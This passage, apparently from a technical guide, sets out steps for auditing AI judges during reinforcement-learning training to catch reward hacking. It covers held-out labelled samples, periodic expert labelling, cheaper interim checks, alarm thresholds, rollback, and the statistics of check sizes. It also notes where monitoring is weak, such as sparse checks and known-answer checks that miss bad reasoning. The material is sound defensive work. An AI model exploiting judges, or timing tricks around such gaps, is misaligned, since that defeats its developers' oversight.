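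5. **Set the sample aside.** Nobody should adjust prompts, weights or thresholds on the traces reserved for the final measurement. Wahi's team tuned a judge until it agreed with 80% of the labels on 15 software projects, but on the full set of 54 the figure was 51.9%.

A small team could do the labelling. Hard2Verify has about four wrong steps per solution, so about 26 solutions would provide 100 wrong steps. At 90 minutes per solution, one round of grading would take roughly 39 hours.

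The audit has to continue during training, because the first sample cannot contain tricks that the model has not yet learned.

6. **Label new outputs at regular intervals.** The main figure is the share of outputs that are wrong but that the panel accepts. A developer could, for example, treat a rise of five percentage points above its starting value as an alarm. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses a different figure, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and treats a fall as reward hacking.
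7. **Use cheaper checks in between.** Exact checks and outside judges can run more often than experts can. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family mark outputs every 20 training steps. The change over time matters more than the level, since a constant difference in strictness between two judges is not a sign of exploitation.
8. **Respond to an alarm.** Stop training, return to a version of the model from before the rise, and read the outputs that the panel accepted. Add any new trick to the test sample and, where possible, write a program that detects it. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but as Rentschler and Roberts point out, it leaves the judges' weakness in place.

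Such an alarm is reliable only if each check covers enough outputs. If 10% of outputs are wrong but accepted at the start, and each check covers 50 outputs, chance alone produces a rise of five percentage points at about one check in five. With 200 outputs, this happens at about one check in 20. Experts would need about 300 hours to grade 200 olympiad-level solutions, so they can do this only a few times in a training run. More frequent checks have to use problems with known answers, and they would miss a model that reaches the right answer by increasingly bad reasoning.
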